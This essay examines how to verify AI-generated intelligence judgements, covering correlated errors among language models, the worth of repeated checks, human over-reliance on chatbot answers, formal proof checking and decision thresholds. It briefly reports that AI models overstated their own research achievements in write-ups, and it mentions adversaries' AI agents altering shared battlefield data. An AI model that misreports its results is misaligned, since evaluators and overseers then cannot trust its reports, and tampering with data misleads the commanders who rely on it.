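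In circular reporting, the reports share a source, so adding analysts doesn't help. Ten people who read the same false manifest will all be misled. Checks that share a method can fail together even if their sources differ, as when photographs from two satellites both miss what is inside a closed container. A reviewer with an interest in a particular answer may stop looking once it appears. A company has a reason to test its own product gently, and a unit that has prepared for a mission may not want to hear that the mission is pointless. Shared tendencies are the hardest to notice, as when two models from different companies have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

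Take the invented manifest that lists 12 crates of vacuum pumps for a food company, which a chatbot described as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst could check the claim in several ways:

| Check | What it shares with the chatbot's report | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same chatbot again | Almost everything | A slip that happens only on some runs |
| Give another company's chatbot the same papers | The manifest, the intercepted call and much of the training text | A misreading peculiar to the first model |
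| Ask a pump engineer | The manifest and the call | Confusing packaging pumps with enrichment pumps |
| Ask the manufacturer what it sold to the food company | Very little, unless the manufacturer is helping the shipper | A false entry on the manifest |

A check has to be independent at the step where an error is likely. The engineer read the same manifest but is still a valuable check, because the weakest step was the inference from "vacuum pumps" to "nuclear".

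### What a positive check is worth

If a claim is unlikely to begin with, one positive result from a good check can leave it unlikely. Suppose one ship in 1,000 on a certain route carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst has a check with a 95% hit rate, meaning that it flags 95% of the ships that carry such parts. It has a 2% false-alarm rate, so it also flags 2% of the ships that do not. Among 100,000 ships, the results would be:

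| Positive checks, all independent | Guilty ships flagged every time | Innocent ships flagged every time | Chance that such a ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two | about 90 | about 40 | 69% |
| Three | about 86 | about 0.8 | 99% |

After one check, a flagged ship is 4.5% likely to be guilty, because innocent ships are so common that the 2% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the guilty ones. A commander who heard only that the check catches 95% of guilty ships might assume the likelihood was 95%.

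The same result follows from a short formula. Each independent positive check multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. The odds start at 1 to 999, so:

```
odds after n positive checks = (1/999) × 47.5^n
```

Now suppose the second and third checks only rerun the first and repeat its errors. They flag the same 95 guilty ships and 1,998 innocent ones, so three positive results leave the probability of guilt at 4.5%. Language models can behave similarly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes questions on which a model is consistently biased toward one wrong answer, so most runs produce that answer.

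Many real checks fall between these extremes. If another company's chatbot repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it will flag 999 of the 1,998 innocent ships that the first one flagged, along with about 90 of the guilty ones. A ship flagged by both would then have about an 8% chance of being guilty, instead of the 69% that independent checks would give.

The starting figure also matters a great deal. If one suspicious ship in ten were guilty, a single positive check would raise the probability to 84%. Officials may have good grounds for starting higher, such as a reliable informant. But if they suspect the ship only because of an intercepted call, and the chatbot's report depends on the same call, they would count the call twice by starting higher.

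### Whether different models make different mistakes

Asking several companies' models the same question is a cheap and fast check, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. One of its datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. More worryingly, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

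To measure how much a panel of models is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

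```
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2
```

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Still, an analyst who treated nine matching answers as nearly certain would be wrong in about one case in 11.

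Forecasting questions are closer to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that comparison is probably too harsh on the models, because the human figure comes from earlier research and Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If three careful forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none reasoned badly.

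A vote also can't help with a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so comparing models two at a time can understate how often the whole group fails together.

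A majority vote among models may be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

There is also evidence in favour of combining models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among independently trained models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a specially trained scoring model, and that this depends above all on the models making different errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software testing, cites research in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. It also warns that coming from different companies is weak evidence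 that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. A second model is therefore better than none, but an agency would have to measure how far the models' errors overlap on its own material before treating the second answer as an independent check.

Today's best models make fewer mistakes than the older ones in these studies, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the remaining mistakes will overlap more.

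Fresh evidence seems to be a better test of an AI's answer than another opinion. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI answers all agreed. Depending on the set of questions, 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Giving them documents with evidence against their answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

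That difference is useful, but right answers are so much more common that many of the changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Among 1,000 unanimous answers, 134 of them wrong, those rates would change 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones. An agency should therefore have a person review a changed answer rather than accept it as a correction.

### People who review a machine's answer

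A person could be a fairly independent check on a chatbot because the two have different weaknesses. But someone who reads the chatbot's answer first may simply adopt it, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their work at the Wharton business school is the basis for the earlier warning in Defense One that users of language models check less and less.

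Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer is 50p, but many people immediately think of £1. Some participants could consult a chatbot on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

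In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, but only 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted it when it was wrong followed its advice 79.8% of the time. That figure may exaggerate the harm, because the people who consulted the chatbot may have been those who could not have solved the puzzle alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is stronger evidence, because access to the chatbot was assigned at random.

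Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though it was wrong about half the time. These results suggest that many users did not know when the chatbot was wrong, contrary to Defense One's report that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

Another experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed it more than half the time.

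Intelligence analysts have training and far more at stake than 20 cents, so they may well do better. The puzzles were also designed to mislead, and Shaw cautioned that controlled puzzles do not show how people use AI in ordinary life (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). But the remedy that worked included instant feedback, which analysts rarely get, and many never learn whether a particular judgement was right.

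An agency could imitate that feedback by slipping test reports with known errors into reviewers' work and telling them afterwards what they missed. It could also have reviewers read the manifest and write down what they think the cargo is before they see the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave did not test that order, but it would at least give the agency an opinion the chatbot had not influenced.

### Proofs, forecasts and research claims

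Mathematicians can now check an AI's work without trusting the AI or the person who used it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a software proof assistant that checks every step of an argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck work by hand.

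The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct because it met four conditions:

1. The formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The whole library compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement. Two separate tools compared them.
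4. The proof was valid, according to several checking programs.

Outside programmers had written some of these checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to be in the others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. This would look like a conflict of interest in most audits, but the source of the proof didn't matter here because anyone else could run the same programs on the same files. One of the independent checkers accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

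The first condition still depended on people. If the formal statement had differed subtly from the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers could have correctly accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. In intelligence work, the equivalent is agreeing in advance what would count as "parts for a nuclear weapons programme".

No program can certify a forecast this way, but people can score it once the outcome is known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so here too adding more models was no substitute for choosing good ones.

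Scores like these show how far to trust a forecaster in general, not whether today's forecast is right. Forecasts must also be specific enough to score. "The group will probably move weapons across the border by Friday" can be scored if someone later finds out what happened, but "the group remains a serious threat" is too vague. Scores can also mislead if officials investigate only the ships an AI system flags, because nobody would discover the guilty ships it missed.

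AI systems' reports on their own research show why claims need independent checks. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, which the evaluators could detect because they could measure the methods' results themselves.

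The ship's cargo is harder to check than any of these:

| Claim | How to check it | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run proof checkers | The files and an agreed statement |
| An event will happen | Wait, then score the forecast | A clear question and a known outcome |
| A training method works | Repeat the experiment | The code, computing time and a fair test |
| A ship carries nuclear parts | Find independent evidence, or open the crates | Access to secret sources or to the ship |

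Some parts of an intelligence report are easier to check. A program can confirm that the manifest lists 12 crates of pumps, and an agency can score a prediction about where the ship will go. But the central claim usually depends on an interpretation of incomplete evidence, much like an AI's write-up of an experiment that nobody can repeat. Opening the crates would settle the question, but officials need good evidence to justify opening them.

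### The probability needed to act

How sure a commander should be depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is true, and L the loss from acting if it is false, both compared with not acting. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)L. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

```
pB > (1 − p)L
p(L + B) > L
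p > L / (L + B)
```

If the loss and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken boarding would do ten times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In the earlier example, two independent positive checks give only 69%, so a third would be needed. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 99.0%, which three checks only just reach.

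Nobody can calculate L and B precisely for a confrontation with China, and reasonable officials will disagree about them. Officials may also refuse to weigh some losses, such as the lives of children in a school, against any benefit. The formula is still useful for exposing bad arguments. An official who wants to board at 69% has to argue that the harm from a mistaken boarding would be less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a justified one. It is better to have that argument before a report arrives, when nobody is yet attached to the mission.

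A reversible step has a much lower threshold. Suppose that sending an aircraft to watch the ship would waste one unit of effort if the cargo is innocent, but bring a benefit of 30 units if it is not. The threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%, so the 4.5% probability after a single positive check would justify sending it. Watching also gives officials time to ask the manufacturer about the pumps or arrange an inspection in port. But watching is reversible only if it is done cautiously. Following a ship closely with armed vessels could cause the confrontation officials were trying to avoid.

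The same method can show when another check is worth the delay. Suppose two independent checks are positive, the loss is ten times the benefit, and a third check would take six hours. Acting immediately at 69% would do more harm than good on average. It is worthwhile to wait for the third check and board only if it is positive, unless the delay would destroy more than about 91% of the benefit. If the loss and benefit were equal, acting immediately would be reasonable, and the third check would be worth the wait only if the delay destroyed less than about 40% of the benefit. A commander who skips a check because time is short should therefore be able to explain what would be lost by waiting and why a mistake would not be much worse.

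### Verifying at the speed of operations

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, argues that faster intelligence allows missions that would otherwise be impossible. His example was the rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Such operations need many units to share a picture that keeps up with events. An intelligence official told the outlet that operators can now draw on dozens or even thousands of data sources, with updates every 15 minutes.

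Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 participants, gives this side some support. Some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Under that limit, people solved 32.6% of the puzzles without the chatbot. Those who used it regularly solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. At these rates, people in a hurry would do better with the chatbot as long as it was right more than about 35% of the time. The comparison is rough because the regular users chose to rely on the chatbot, but on many tasks current models are right much more often than 35% of the time.

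Average accuracy is a poor guide, however, when one mistake does far more harm than one success does good. Critics also doubt that human approval provides much protection at this speed. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that keeping people in control of AI-supported decisions may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The pressure tends to grow during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One that commanders run out of prepared targets after about two weeks and start demanding new ones. The official also suggested that the Pentagon had been too rushed to monitor how AI tools affect their users.

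Slowing down is not enough by itself, though. In the same timed experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 72.3% of the time with the 30-second limit and 74.6% of the time with no limit. An officer with an extra hour to approve a strike would do better to look for new evidence than to reread the AI's report.

The two sides are often thinking of different operations. A downed pilot may be captured within hours, so delay is extremely dangerous, and a rescue team can turn back if the location proves wrong. A building that has stood for years will usually still be there tomorrow, and nobody can undo a missile strike on it. It is reasonable to accept a lower probability that the report is correct for the rescue than for the strike, even if the same AI system produced both reports. The need for speed is a good reason to skip a check only when waiting would do more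 harm than the check could prevent.

An agency can reduce the conflict between speed and checking by preparing before a crisis. It can measure how often its AI tools repeat one another's errors and decide which specialists to call at night. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried in March 2026 that military users might become too dependent on a single untrustworthy tool. Buying a second tool would reduce that dependence, but much less if both tools make the same mistakes or read the same data.

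A shared picture of the battlefield makes that last problem worse. Bradley warned that the new streams of data are useful only if people can trust them, and that adversaries' AI agents are finding new ways to access and alter such data. If one succeeded, every unit that relied on the picture could receive the same false entry at the next update. Their agreement would reflect a single source, so a commander would need evidence from outside the system, such as a radio call to someone who could see the target.
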